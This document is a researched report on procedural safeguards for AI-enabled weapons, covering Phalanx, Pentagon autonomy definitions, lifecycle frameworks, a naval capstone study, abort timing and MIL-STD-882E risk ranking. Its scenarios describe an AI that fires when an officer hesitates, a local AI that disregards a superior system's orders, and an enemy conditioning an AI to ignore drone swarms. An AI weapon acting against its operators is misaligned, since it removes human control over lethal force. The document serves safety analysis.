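# Procedural safeguards for AI-enabled weapons, from design to retirement

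## What procedural safeguards are and where they come from

A procedural safeguard is a safety measure that people carry out while a system is in use, in addition to the safety features its designers built in. For weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI), these include obeying orders on where and when the weapon may fire, checking a target before attacking it, monitoring how the system performs and withdrawing it when it performs badly. Their main purpose is to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon strikes people or objects that its commander or operator did not mean to attack. Safety engineers first developed the concept for industrial plants and machinery. It was applied in 2016 to machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data, and in 2021 researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School applied it to weapons decisions.

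### An example: the Phalanx gun

US warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, as their last defence against missiles. According to the US Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It also ceases fire automatically, according to an older US Department of Defense fact sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, which dates the gun's operational tests to 1977.

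Engineers built all of this into the gun. The crew's part begins with choosing the mode. The naval training text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* describes an automatic and a manual mode for air defence, with one local and one remote control panel. A US Navy fact file from 2004 describes a newer version of the gun that also fires at small fast boats and helicopters. A person stays in the loop for those targets, presumably because a fast boat may belong to a fisherman, while what looks like an incoming missile is seldom anything else.

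On a US ship, the captain has to settle these matters before combat. *Battle Orders*, a naval course slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists equipment modes among the things a captain's written orders must cover. It also raises the question of how much latitude to release weapons the tactical action officer, who directs the fight for the captain, should have. The crew can also enter instructions by hand to select and adjust the combat system's automatic reactions. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Department of Defense specification for ships' manuals, includes these instructions in its definition of "doctrine". The specification also requires manuals to describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, so that supervisors can write sensible doctrine.

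Aegis, the larger combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, divides the work between crew and software differently. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-engineering command, operators select a weapon and the software calculates the timing and the intercept point. Phalanx and Aegis both predate the current wave of machine learning. A crew that works with a learned model still faces the same division of labour, but nobody wrote down the model's rules.

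### Types of weapon

An *AI-enabled weapon system* is a weapon, or a system that feeds targets to one, in which AI performs a function that affects the use of force. The term is broad enough to take in decision aids that only make recommendations, some of which may fall outside the best-known official scheme. That scheme is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapons by who picks the target:

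- A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, once activated, engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may pick a single target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A whole class of targets, such as one model of tank, does not qualify as a group.
- An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
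- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch and halt engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx in automatic mode, with a sailor at the panel, fits this description.

Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator" from its 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon. The new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change made little difference to the meaning.

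Which of these categories a weapon falls into depends partly on procedure, not just hardware. The department counts "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target after launch, as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics that make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the targets the operator chose. If a crew fires the same missile carelessly into a crowded area, that justification no longer holds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives a more recent example. The defence company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. Standing procedure is thus part of the reason the drones are used as semi-autonomous weapons.

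The line is also unclear in the field. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, only for the tanks to scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, because the operator selected a formation that no longer exists. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That deadline has passed, and no reissued version appears to be public.

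### Four strategies for safety

The label "procedural" comes from attempts to classify safety measures in engineering. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, had divided risk management into inherent, passive, active and procedural strategies by 1996. The version that reached AI has a separate history. In *Safe Design*, the Swedish philosopher Hansson (2006) listed four practices common to many fields of engineering: inherently safe design, safety factors, automatic shutdown through negative feedback, and multiple independent barriers. He also mentioned operator education, maintenance and incident reporting as important, but left them outside the four. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) gathered 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted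 them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards, which gave what people do its own category.

The scheme is based on a distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they are unknown and sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes. Hansson imagined a shipbuilder whose analysis shows that a new ship is practically unsinkable and that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life saved. A good engineer would still fit the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong. Lifeboats come with evacuation routines, which are procedures, and the same argument applies to procedures for weapons. Such procedures offer some protection against hazards (conditions that could lead to an accident) that the designers missed or misjudged.

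*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applied the four strategies to learned models, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extended that work. Both papers define safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Their examples range from surgical robots to loan approval, and neither paper is about weapons.

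Bonnie Johnson's group at the Naval Postgraduate School extended this work to weapons. For *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller et al., 2021), the group spent a year studying AI decision aids for tactical use, mainly in air and missile defence. They reviewed literature, consulted experts, built threat scenarios and traced possible failures to root causes, with student teams doing much of the analysis. They concluded that AI in weapons decisions brings new and dangerous kinds of failure whose causes may be hard to detect, predict or prevent, and they sorted the remedies under the same four headings.

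| Strategy | Ordinary engineering | Machine learning, after Varshney | Weapons decision aids, after Johnson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design: remove the hazard | Fill an airship with something other than hydrogen | Use models that people can interpret; drop variables that do not cause the outcome | The same two methods |
| Safety reserves: leave a margin | Build a bridge for twice its maximum load | Optimise for the worst plausible conditions | Validate the training data; allow enough time and resources for training |
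| Safe fail: stay safe when something breaks | Fuses, dead man's switches | Let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person | Human override and manual operation; self-diagnosis by the system |
| Procedural safeguards: add measures beyond the design | Audits, training, posted warnings | Software that guides and warns its users; open data for public audit | Audits, training, posted warnings, continuing evaluation |

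Varshney's version of a safety reserve is closer to the engineering original than the version from Johnson's group. Let θ stand for whatever the designer does not know about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the expected error of a model h under those conditions, and R\*(θ) for the lowest error that any model could reach if θ were known. The designer then picks the h that minimises the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ). This is the counterpart of a bridge's safety factor. Johnson's group lists checking training data for gaps and errors as a safety reserve, which is good practice but provides no spare capacity for conditions worse than expected.

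The entry for procedural safeguards is even less detailed. Three of its four items are generic ones that engineers would list for a factory. It omits rules of engagement (a military authority's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used) and the check of a target before an attack. The study is a framework and a research agenda. Johnson and colleagues did not test any of the safeguards, and wrote that each strategy still needs careful study for every application.

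### Where engineering ends and procedure begins

The table's placement of human override is also puzzling. Johnson's group puts it under safe fail, alongside fuses and self-diagnosis, but an override depends on a person as well as equipment. Engineers supply a button and a link that carries the command in time, and an operator then has to watch the system, recognise that something is wrong and press the button.

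Varshney and Alemzadeh have the same problem with surgical robots, where human work falls under three of their four safety categories. They treat a surgeon's supervision of automated suturing as inherently safe design, because the surgeon can inspect the robot's plan. They classify switching to manual surgery when the robot fails as safe fail, and simulating rare failures in a virtual environment as a procedural safeguard, although engineers can run the simulations long before any surgery.

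Procedural safeguards have two definitions. Varshney defines them as measures beyond those designed into a system's core functionality. Johnson (2022), in the workshop talk *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, adds that they occur during operations. A measure can easily meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, a warning that software shows its user appears during operations but is part of the software's design.

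A more useful test is whether the protection still works when nobody follows a procedure. *Engineered safety* is safety built into hardware, software or training data that passes this test. A *procedural safeguard* is a safety measure, beyond what is built into the system, that people carry out during operation, so it fails the test by definition. Many real measures have both engineered and procedural parts, and it helps to separate them. For example, the US directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to either break it off or obtain further input from the operator. Both responses are engineered, but asking for input protects people only to the extent that the operator thinks carefully before answering. Training people counts as procedural even when it happens before operation, because it works only through what they later do. Testing a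 weapon before fielding provides knowledge that both kinds of safeguard depend on, but is not itself a safeguard of either kind.

The split matters in practice because the two halves fail for different reasons, one of which is lack of time. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that handing a case to a person suits only applications with long enough time scales. When events take milliseconds, the only option is something like a dead man's switch that stops the system in a reasonable manner. Johnson and colleagues accept the same constraint for air defence and argue that engagement decisions may have to become more automated as the available time shrinks. When a person has no time to intervene, any procedural protection has to come from earlier decisions, such as the captain's choice of mode.

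### What machine learning changes

Conventional software follows rules that one programmer wrote and another can read. A learned model's behaviour comes from its training data and depends heavily on the situation in which it is used. Johnson describes such systems as non-deterministic, though the term is imprecise because many trained models, once frozen, always give the same output for the same input. The difficulty is that models used on the battlefield keep encountering inputs that nobody has tested.

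The mathematics of training makes the problem precise. Let X be an input, say a radar track, and Y the correct label, hostile or harmless. A loss function L scores how far the model's answer h(X) is from Y. The designer would like to minimise the expected loss over everything the model will ever meet:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Nobody can calculate R(h), because nobody knows the true distribution of tracks and labels. Developers therefore train the model to minimise the average loss over m collected examples, (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), and hope that this average is close to R(h). Varshney and Alemzadeh explain how this approach can fail. The examples may come from different conditions than those the model meets in use, as when a navy trains on peacetime recordings and then faces an enemy who jams its radar. They may come from the right conditions but not include some rare combination, so the model's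 answer there rests only on its built-in assumptions. Even a model with a low R(h) can do badly in the handful of engagements it faces, because results in a few cases can differ widely from the average.

Testing narrows these gaps but does not close them. Johnson presented a student thesis by Daniel Edwards in which learned models predicted whether a ship with a laser weapon would win or lose against a drone swarm. Across three kinds of model and two firing tactics, the predictions were right in 77 to 97 per cent of the simulated fights, with 34 or 35 fights in each test. One model never made the dangerous error of predicting a win when the ship would lose, but after only 35 fights, the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. More simulations would shrink that figure, but only for the kinds of fight that the simulator's builders thought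 of. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider the range of outcomes for systems that act in the physical world so vast that listing them all is nearly impossible.

The engineered strategies are of limited help. Requiring models that people can interpret is hard when the task is to recognise objects in sensor data, and in 2016 Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car built with such models. Letting the model decline uncertain cases works where it has seen plenty of examples. Its confidence is fairly meaningless in regions without training data, so they recommend that a person always examine rare combinations.

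Machine learning therefore makes procedures more important. Some of the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards have been applied, will appear only in use. The people using the weapon may know things that the training data could not contain, such as a ferry route that opened last week. Their knowledge helps only if they also know the limits of what the model was trained on, and someone has to tell them that before they go to sea.

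### The stages of a weapon's life

A weapon's lifecycle runs from planning and design through development, deployment and operation to retirement. Planners first decide what the weapon is for and where it will be used. Developers then build it, gather data and train its models, and testers find out how it performs. Deployment includes fielding, which the US Department of Defense defines as making a weapon available for operational use, however it was bought, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. During operation, crews use and maintain the weapon while engineers update its software, so a system several years into service may differ considerably from the one that passed its tests. Johnson's list of phases stops at operations and support, but retirement belongs on it too, because people must decide to take a weapon out of service and then carry out that decision.

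## How safety work is divided across the lifecycle

Much of what people need to carry out a procedural safeguard comes from earlier stages of the lifecycle. For example, to abort an attack that a weapon has already begun, an operator needs the button and communications link that any override requires, a display that shows what the weapon is about to hit, and a weapon that can still turn away. Designers provide these or leave them out, often years before the operator first sees the weapon.

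The operator also needs enough time. An abort succeeds only if

t_notice + t_decide + t_link + t_respond < t_available

The first two terms are the time the operator takes to see that something is wrong and to decide what to do. The next two are the delay in sending the order and the time the weapon needs to turn away. All four have to fit between the first visible sign of trouble and impact.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone starts its dive 600 metres from the target at 60 metres per second, so impact is 10 seconds away. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice a mistake and 2 to decide to abort, the order takes 1 second to arrive, and the drone takes 2 seconds to pull away. The abort works because it takes 9 seconds in total. If engineers later raise the dive speed to 100 metres per second, only 6 seconds remain, and an operator following the same procedure at the same pace will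 be too late. Training can help the operator notice and decide slightly faster, but the rest of the timing depends on the weapon's design.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, wants defence departments to decide before development starts how they will turn soldiers' needs into hardware and software requirements. The UK Ministry of Defence says in its AI policy that the same concept may succeed or fail depending on choices at any point in the lifecycle.

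### From nine stages to four

IEEE, the engineers' professional body that also writes technical standards, published a detailed division of this work in October 2024. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) is meant to help people identify the technical questions behind legal requirements and work out who is responsible at each point. It has nine stages:

1. Before development
2. Research and development
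3. Procurement
4. Testing
5. Training people and fitting the system to them
6. Political and strategic questions
7. Command of the wider operation
8. Use by tactical units
9. Review, reuse or retirement

Some stages in the list have to follow others, but many overlap, and testing and training continue for as long as the weapon is in service. The framework also has five activities that people repeat at every stage.

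Zena Assaad and Adam Hepworth's *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (2025) reduces this to four stages and three activities. The stages are plan, design, develop and deploy, with testing included in "develop" and maintenance in "deploy". At each stage, people review the legal and policy requirements, consider the humans involved and assess the risks. Assaad is an engineer at the Australian National University, and Hepworth directs the Australian Army's office for robotic and autonomous systems.

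Assaad and Hepworth also reworded the first activity, replacing "ethical" with "regulatory" and "concerns" with "requirements", because they considered ethics too broad and subjective for a technical model. The new wording is easier to work with because an engineer can show that a system meets a requirement. But it also narrows the question, since a concern may remain after every requirement has been met.

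They tried the model on an imaginary command-and-control system. A tactical commander has drones, ground robots and crewed vehicles, all linked by AI software that finds and tracks threats and proposes responses. Human and machine teammates cross-check each possible threat. The commander then verifies it, with a legal review led by people, and authorises a particular action or declines to. During an attack, the commander keeps watching and makes sure that the threat is still valid. Afterwards the software sends an unmanned team to check the result. The model divides the preparation for all this into twelve tasks:

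| Stage | Law and policy | The people | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Identify the rules that apply; fall back on technical standards where there are none | Work out what training everyone needs, including maintainers and designers | Forecast technical, legal and training risks |
| Design | Find the rules for each platform and any conflicts between them | Plan training for each platform and for the whole network | Add the detailed risks of each platform |
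| Develop | Show compliance through tests of each platform and of the network | Test the commander and operators as part of the system | Add new risks and re-rate old ones in light of the tests |
| Deploy | Settle who supports each platform and what each operating environment requires | Check that maintainers are qualified and that training works | Write a separate assessment for each operating environment |

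As the row for development shows, Assaad and Hepworth want platforms tested both alone and as part of a network, because a platform that works alone may fail in a network. For example, an abort order may stop the drone that receives it while the software hands the same target to a second drone. Testing either drone alone would not reveal this problem.

The paper also requires someone to be responsible for each task, and calls for records, logs and key decisions to be kept throughout. Its tables describe tasks without assigning them to particular posts, so each armed force would have to do that itself. The paper's case is a hypothetical in which nothing goes wrong, so it shows only that the tables can be filled in, although the paper describes it as demonstrating the model's effectiveness.

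The shorter model has drawbacks too. It has no retirement stage and no procurement stage, when officials compare a vendor's product with what the planners asked for. If the product has a slower link than the plan assumed, procurement is the cheapest time to find out.

### What the system does when nobody decides

In Assaad and Hepworth's case, the software takes no further action if the commander makes no decision. That default suits a commander choosing whether to attack, but it would be dangerous for a ship under missile attack, because it may be hit while the software waits.

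Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) begin *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* with a fictional example of the opposite default. A young officer on night watch hesitates over an alert, and the ship's AI fires a laser at the missile once it crosses a preset threshold. They later suggest a milder response for decision aids, in which the software updates its recommendation if the user doesn't answer within a set time.

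These defaults call for quite different abort procedures. A confused operator can prevent an attack by doing nothing if silence means "hold", but has to notice the mistake and act within seconds if silence means "fire". Planners have to choose the default, possibly a different one for each kind of target, before anyone can write the procedure or train a crew on it.

The study was a capstone project by five master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School, supervised by Bonnie Johnson. The team included two Missile Defense Agency employees and a Marine Corps pilot. They modelled a generic air-defence engagement in four steps (sense, communicate, engage and assess the kill) and then looked for failures in three scenarios:

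- **A ballistic missile.** A missile, probably with a nuclear warhead, is heading for the United States. The AI recommends one response, while the crew's own concept of operations (the document that describes how they intend to fight) points to another.
- **A drone swarm.** A destroyer has met many swarms of drones, all of them harmless. A smaller swarm approaches, the AI does not recognise it as a threat, and it attacks. The team added that an enemy could send harmless swarms on purpose, to teach the AI to ignore them.
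- **An airfield.** A strategic-level AI tells the local defence system to deal with enemy bombers. The local system disagrees and goes after cruise missiles instead.

The team found 29 distinct failure modes in these scenarios. Nineteen had an operational cause, such as an outdated concept of operations, 15 had a cause in the AI's programming, and some had both. All 29 affected the "communicate" step, in which people and machines share information and choose a response. Only eight involved the interaction between human and machine, but the team still thought developers should give it significant attention.

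### How the capstone spread the work

Cruz and colleagues then assigned remedies to five phases of US weapons acquisition: concept refinement, technology development, system development and demonstration, production, and operations and support. For example, when the AI and the crew disagree, the crew may lose time choosing between them. To address this, the programme office sets a maximum response time during concept refinement. Developers then program the software to update its advice when that time runs out. Once the system is in service, trainers teach crews to decide within the limit. Without the earlier steps, crews would train to a limit that was not built into the software.

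The lists for the five phases contain 41 entries, because the team added ten ordinary computer hazards, such as power loss, and listed two failure modes twice. Counting the entries by phase gives a clearer picture than the study's summary:

| When the remedy needs work | Entries |
|---|---|
| Only before deployment | 6 |
| Only after deployment | 5 |
| Both before and after | 30 |

The team concluded that most of the risks can be mitigated before deployment and that fixing them later would take substantial work. However, 35 of the 41 entries also need attention in service, which early work makes possible but does not replace. For example, someone has to update data on enemy tactics at least monthly and revise the concept of operations at least once a year.

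Many of the remedies are also vague. For five different failures in the missile scenario, the production list gives only the word "programming". More seriously, the team listed seven safety concerns about the "engage" step and wrote that these "point to the need for a manual override function", but none of the five phase lists includes an override. A programme office that worked from those lists would not assign anyone to design an override, test it or teach people to use it.

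The team's risk ratings call for even more caution. For each failure mode, they chose one of five levels of likelihood and one of five levels of impact, combined them into a low, moderate or high risk, and averaged the results. The missile scenario came out as moderate and the other two as high. The systems were hypothetical, so the team called the risks "unquantifiable" and judged them from experience. They also used a framework that the US government had written for the security and privacy of information systems, an odd choice for assessing a missile engagement.

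Some of the team's judgements conflict. They rated an AI's failure to update urgent advice as low risk in one place, assuming that it would update continually, and as high risk in another, where they did not assume this. In one chapter they rated the potential impact of conflicting recommendations as critical, and in the next as minor. They rated the impact of user error as minor "because the AI will be making the recommendations", yet they also cited the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down a civilian airliner after trusting their combat system too much.

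The team also did not rate the same risks before and after mitigation. Their last chapter gives a "final risk posture", but it covers three broad themes instead of the individual failure modes. On five-point scales for probability and severity respectively, distrust of the AI scores 2 and 4, poor training data 3 and 4, and bias 4 and 4. The accompanying chart appears to swap the two scales. The chapter names remedies for each theme but does not estimate how much they would help, so the study cannot show that spreading safety work over five phases reduces risk by any particular amount. Its value lies in its list of failures and its first attempt to say when to address each one.

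### One safeguard from start to finish

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is more helpful on overrides. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled this toolkit with 49 participants from technical, military, legal and political fields, and organised it by the nine IEEE stages. They recommend designing the means of human intervention before development starts, with more intervention where the risk is higher. These include cross-checks, limits on decision speed and ways to override or deactivate a system. Developers then build these controls, buyers and testers check them, and instructors teach people how to use them.

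The table below applies that division of work to an abort procedure. The entries on aborting, and some of the posts and records, are illustrative.

| Stage | What people decide | Who is responsible | What record they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Whether operators must be able to abort, how much time they need, and what the weapon does if it receives no order | Political and strategic leaders | Concept of operations; accepted levels of risk |
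| Research and development | How the display, control and link will give operators that time | Designers and developers, with future operators | Design file; known limits of the model and its data |
| Procurement | Whether the product on sale meets the requirement | Procurement officials | Contract terms; comparison of product and plan |
| Testing | Whether real operators can stop an attack, including with a poor link | Test engineers, with lawyers and operators | Test results, including failed aborts |
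| Education and training | What should prompt an abort, and what to do if it fails | Training officials | Syllabus; each operator's results |
| Political and strategic questions | Whether a failed abort could escalate a conflict, and whether to accept that | Political leaders | Briefings and written decisions |
| Command and tactical use | Whether this mission leaves time to abort; whether to abort this attack | Commanders and operators | Targeting log; data recorded by the weapon |
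| Review, reuse or retirement | Whether aborts worked as planned, and whether to keep, change, pause or retire the system | Reviewers, who report to leaders and developers | Comparison of results with the original risk assessment |

An operator who fires the weapon depends on decisions made by people in six earlier rows of the table. The operator will never meet most of them, and many will have changed jobs by then. A commander therefore has to rely on their records to learn, for example, that the designers allowed four seconds for noticing a mistake and that the testers never tried the abort at night.

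Records also help after a failure. Suppose an abort order arrives too late. The weapon's log shows when the operator pressed the button, the test results show how long the link normally takes, and the design file shows how much time the designers expected to be available. Investigators can compare the three to find out whether the operator was slow, the link was bad or the margin was too small from the start. Without the earlier records, they have only the log, which makes the operator the easiest person to blame.

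Some participants in the AutoPractices Project thought its definition of human agency focused on the moment of use, but most of their suggestions concerned the early stages of the lifecycle. This emphasis on early stages fits the abort example well, although the project's toolkit gathers expert opinion and does not measure whether its practices prevent accidents.

### Two meanings of "lifecycle"

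So far "lifecycle" has meant a series of stages with tasks attached. In *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026), Dorsey, Assaad and two colleagues argue that the word has a second meaning, and that confusing the two leads to different ideas about who is responsible for what. The four, a lawyer, an engineer, a political theorist and a scholar of international relations, published the piece a week before UN consultations on military AI in Geneva. Assaad, the engineer, also helped write the four-stage model, and Ingvild Bode, the international relations scholar, leads the AutoPractices Project.

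For engineers, they write, a lifecycle is a linear sequence that brings a system into operation and shows where tests and other safety work belong. Some activities repeat, but the sequence as a whole moves forward. Lawyers and social scientists often mean what the four call the socio-technical lifecycle, the continuing interaction between a technology and the people, organisations, laws and political incentives around it. On this view, accountability comes from relationships between engineers, commanders, procurement officials and others, and many of the biggest risks don't belong to any single stage.

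The contrast is a little too sharp. The nine stages come from IEEE, an engineering body, and they overlap. Dorsey and colleagues also accept that engineers already govern systems throughout their lives. They want to add questions about human control and moral responsibility from the planning stage onwards, beginning with whether to use the system at all.

People disagree about that first question. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver safely and ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a given concept can be, provided that people follow its policy. It also says it cannot list which concepts are acceptable and which are not. An official who starts from that position will tend to look for a process that makes a weapon acceptable, while one who starts from Dorsey and colleagues' question may stop the project before there is a process to follow.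 The four-stage model doesn't resolve this disagreement, because Assaad and Hepworth left ethics outside its scope.

The engineers' version catches errors like the capstone's missing override. If a programme office draws up a table with a row for each stage, an override that nobody has designed leaves an empty cell. Continuous discussion among lawyers, commanders and developers could easily miss this gap, since each group may assume that another is responsible for the override.

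The drone swarm case is harder for the engineers' version to handle. The developers may have used all the data they had, and the testers may have tested every swarm they knew about. The danger comes from weeks of harmless encounters with the enemy, which affect the crew as well as the software. Cruz and colleagues' monthly updates may correct how the software assesses the threat, but they won't restore the attention of sailors who have watched fifty swarms pass without incident. To deal with that, someone has to bring together what the crew, the trainers and the developers each know.

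Each view addresses part of the problem at the airfield. Testing the whole network, as Assaad and Hepworth recommend, should reveal that the two AI systems can disagree. Cruz and colleagues would handle the disagreement mostly through better programming, but programmers can't decide which system should prevail, because that depends on which commander has authority over the airfield's defences. The commanders have to agree on that before anyone writes the code.

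The socio-technical view is weakest after something has gone wrong. If responsibility emerges from relationships among a dozen groups, none of them may end up responsible. A commander who wants to know why an abort failed needs to know who accepted the time margin, and that person is easier to identify under the engineers' version.

### When a lifecycle becomes a checklist

Dorsey and colleagues warn that lifecycle frameworks may turn into "another procedural checklist". A framework that names the stages without providing real oversight can make a programme look responsible while doing little to limit harmful uses. Participants in the AutoPractices Project raised a similar worry about testing, where staff may work through a list of legal and ethical points just to get a system delivered. The project's toolkit contains 54 practices, so it could easily be used as a checklist too.

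Checklists are useful when the answers can change what happens next. The AutoPractices Project itself suggests checklists and flowcharts that tell users what to do at different levels of risk. An entry such as "Abort function tested: yes" gives whoever approves the weapon before fielding nothing to act on. If the form instead shows that operators stopped 17 of 20 simulated attacks, and that all three failures occurred while the link was jammed, the approver has a reason to keep the weapon out of areas where the enemy jams signals. The more detailed entry takes no longer to read, but it requires someone to run the 20 trials.

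Dorsey and colleagues mainly recommend documentation, which Assaad and Hepworth also require. They want organisations to record the intended uses, the assumptions behind them, the test methods, the system's limits, human reviews and the lessons from actual use. Records from the field should inform later designs, tests and purchases. Most of this is ordinary engineering practice, but recording how people make decisions with the system, as well as how the system performs, is new.

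A record also has to reach someone who can act on it. The AutoPractices Project asks organisations to make sure that people read and understand the documentation on training data. Bode (2026) told the UN meeting that armed forces need channels to carry knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command, and stressed an organisational culture open to feedback. An operator who is reprimanded for aborting an attack on what turns out to be a real enemy vehicle will probably wait longer before aborting the next time. That delay reduces the time margin that the designers set years earlier, and the designers will learn about it only if someone is willing to record it.

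## How far a procedure can stand in for engineering

Writing an abort procedure costs much less than redesigning a drone, so a programme short of money or time has a reason to write the procedure and leave the drone unchanged. The main American rule against this is in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which ranks procedures last among the ways to reduce a risk. The standard applies to trucks and radars as well as weapons, and covers a system's whole life, including disposal. Its separate scheme for software fits learned models badly.

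### From hazard to accepted risk

The standard deals with *mishaps*, which are unintentional events that kill or injure people or damage equipment, property or the environment. Risk combines how bad a mishap would be with how likely it is. The process has eight steps, some of which engineers may have to repeat:

1. Write down how the programme will manage hazards, and set up a log to track them.
2. Identify the hazards in the hardware, the software, the way people use the system and the places where they will use it.
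3. Rate the severity and probability of each possible mishap.
4. List measures that could reduce the risk, and estimate how much each would help.
5. Choose measures and put them in place.
6. Verify that the measures are in place and that they work.
7. Have the proper authority accept the residual risk before anyone is exposed to it.
8. Keep looking for new hazards for as long as the system is in service.

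Suppose a drone carries a classifier, a learned model that labels vehicles in the camera image as military or civilian. One hazard is that the classifier labels a bus as a troop carrier and the drone attacks it. The standard rates severity as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more, so almost every mistaken attack on people is catastrophic. Because that is the highest level, a mistake that kills one farmer gets the same rating as one that kills forty passengers.

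Engineers then combine severity with one of six probability levels. The figures below come from an optional appendix, and programmes may set their own.

| Probability | Example figures | Risk if catastrophic | Risk if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium |
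| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium |
| Eliminated | Cannot happen | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The result depends heavily on the unit of exposure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier makes this mistake once in every 5,000 vehicles, and that the drone attacks each time. The probability per vehicle is 0.0002, which counts as remote, so the risk is serious. But if the drone examines 2,000 vehicles a month, engineers should expect 0.4 mistaken attacks a month. The mishap is frequent when measured by the month, so the risk is high. The programme has to document its definitions of probability but has considerable freedom in choosing them.

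Procedures are harder to verify than hardware. Engineers can test an interlock, a device that physically blocks an action until certain conditions hold. A diagram in the standard's software guidance lists technical manuals and training as the means of verification for operators. A programme might therefore mark a procedure as verified once it has been printed and taught, even though the mandatory text requires evidence that every measure is effective. Trials that count how many mistaken attacks operators stop would be much better evidence.

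Finally, an official accepts the residual risk. If the risk is serious or high, a user representative has to agree first, but nobody has to represent the passengers on the bus. When a weapon is about to be fielded, the user representative comes from a command or agency that speaks for the people who will use it.

### Why procedures come last

In step 4, the standard says, engineers should apply an order of precedence that runs from the most effective kind of measure to the least. The examples apply it to the drone:

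1. **Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design.** Buy an unarmed surveillance drone.
2. **Change the design to reduce the risk.** Fit a smaller warhead, so that a mistake harms fewer people.
3. **Add engineered features or devices.** Fit an interlock that blocks the attack if a second sensor disagrees with the classifier.
4. **Add warning devices.** Sound an alarm when the image is too poor for the classifier to be reliable.
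5. **Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** Tell operators to compare each target with a recent photograph of the area.

Engineers are supposed to move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. For weapons, the first option, eliminating the hazard, is often unavailable because the drone needs its explosive to work as a weapon. Safety then depends more on the options lower on the list.

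The Department of Defense's rules on probability give part of the rationale for this order, which the department does not argue for at length. Under these rules, no amount of doctrine, training or warning can move a hazard to "eliminated", because the hazard is still there when somebody forgets the procedure. An interlock works the same way on every flight without relying on the crew to carry out a procedure each time.

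A decent procedure may save lives without moving a hazard down even one probability level in the table. Suppose that comparing the target with a photograph catches nine mistakes in ten, and that crews do it properly eight times in ten. The procedure then stops 72 per cent of mistaken attacks, which makes them about 3.6 times rarer. But most of the levels in the table are ten times apart, and "remote" spans a factor of a thousand.

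People also follow procedures less closely over time. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) lists lessons from the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, including that systems drift towards higher risk and that operator error is a product of the operator's environment. A crew that skips the photograph on a busy night without ill effect will find it easier to skip the next one.

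The standard advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone to reduce the risk from catastrophic and critical hazards. Mistaken attacks on people are nearly always catastrophic, so this advice covers most of what can go wrong with a weapon's classifier.

It is only advice, however, because the sentence uses "should", whereas binding requirements in the standard use "shall". Programmes also apply the order of precedence within limits of cost, schedule and performance, so a manager who records that a second sensor would delay the drone by a year has a documented reason to choose a measure lower on the list. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes borrowing from a safety standard for road vehicles, argues that the military standard does little to define which measures suit which level of risk.

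### How the standard treats software

Engineers can estimate how often a bolt will fail from records of similar bolts. Software is usually specific to one application and has no comparable record, so the standard does not allow programmes to assess it by severity and probability alone. Programmes first place each software function in one of five *software control categories*, based on how much control the software has. They then combine the category with the severity of the possible mishap to get a *software criticality index*, shown in the four columns on the right.

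| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
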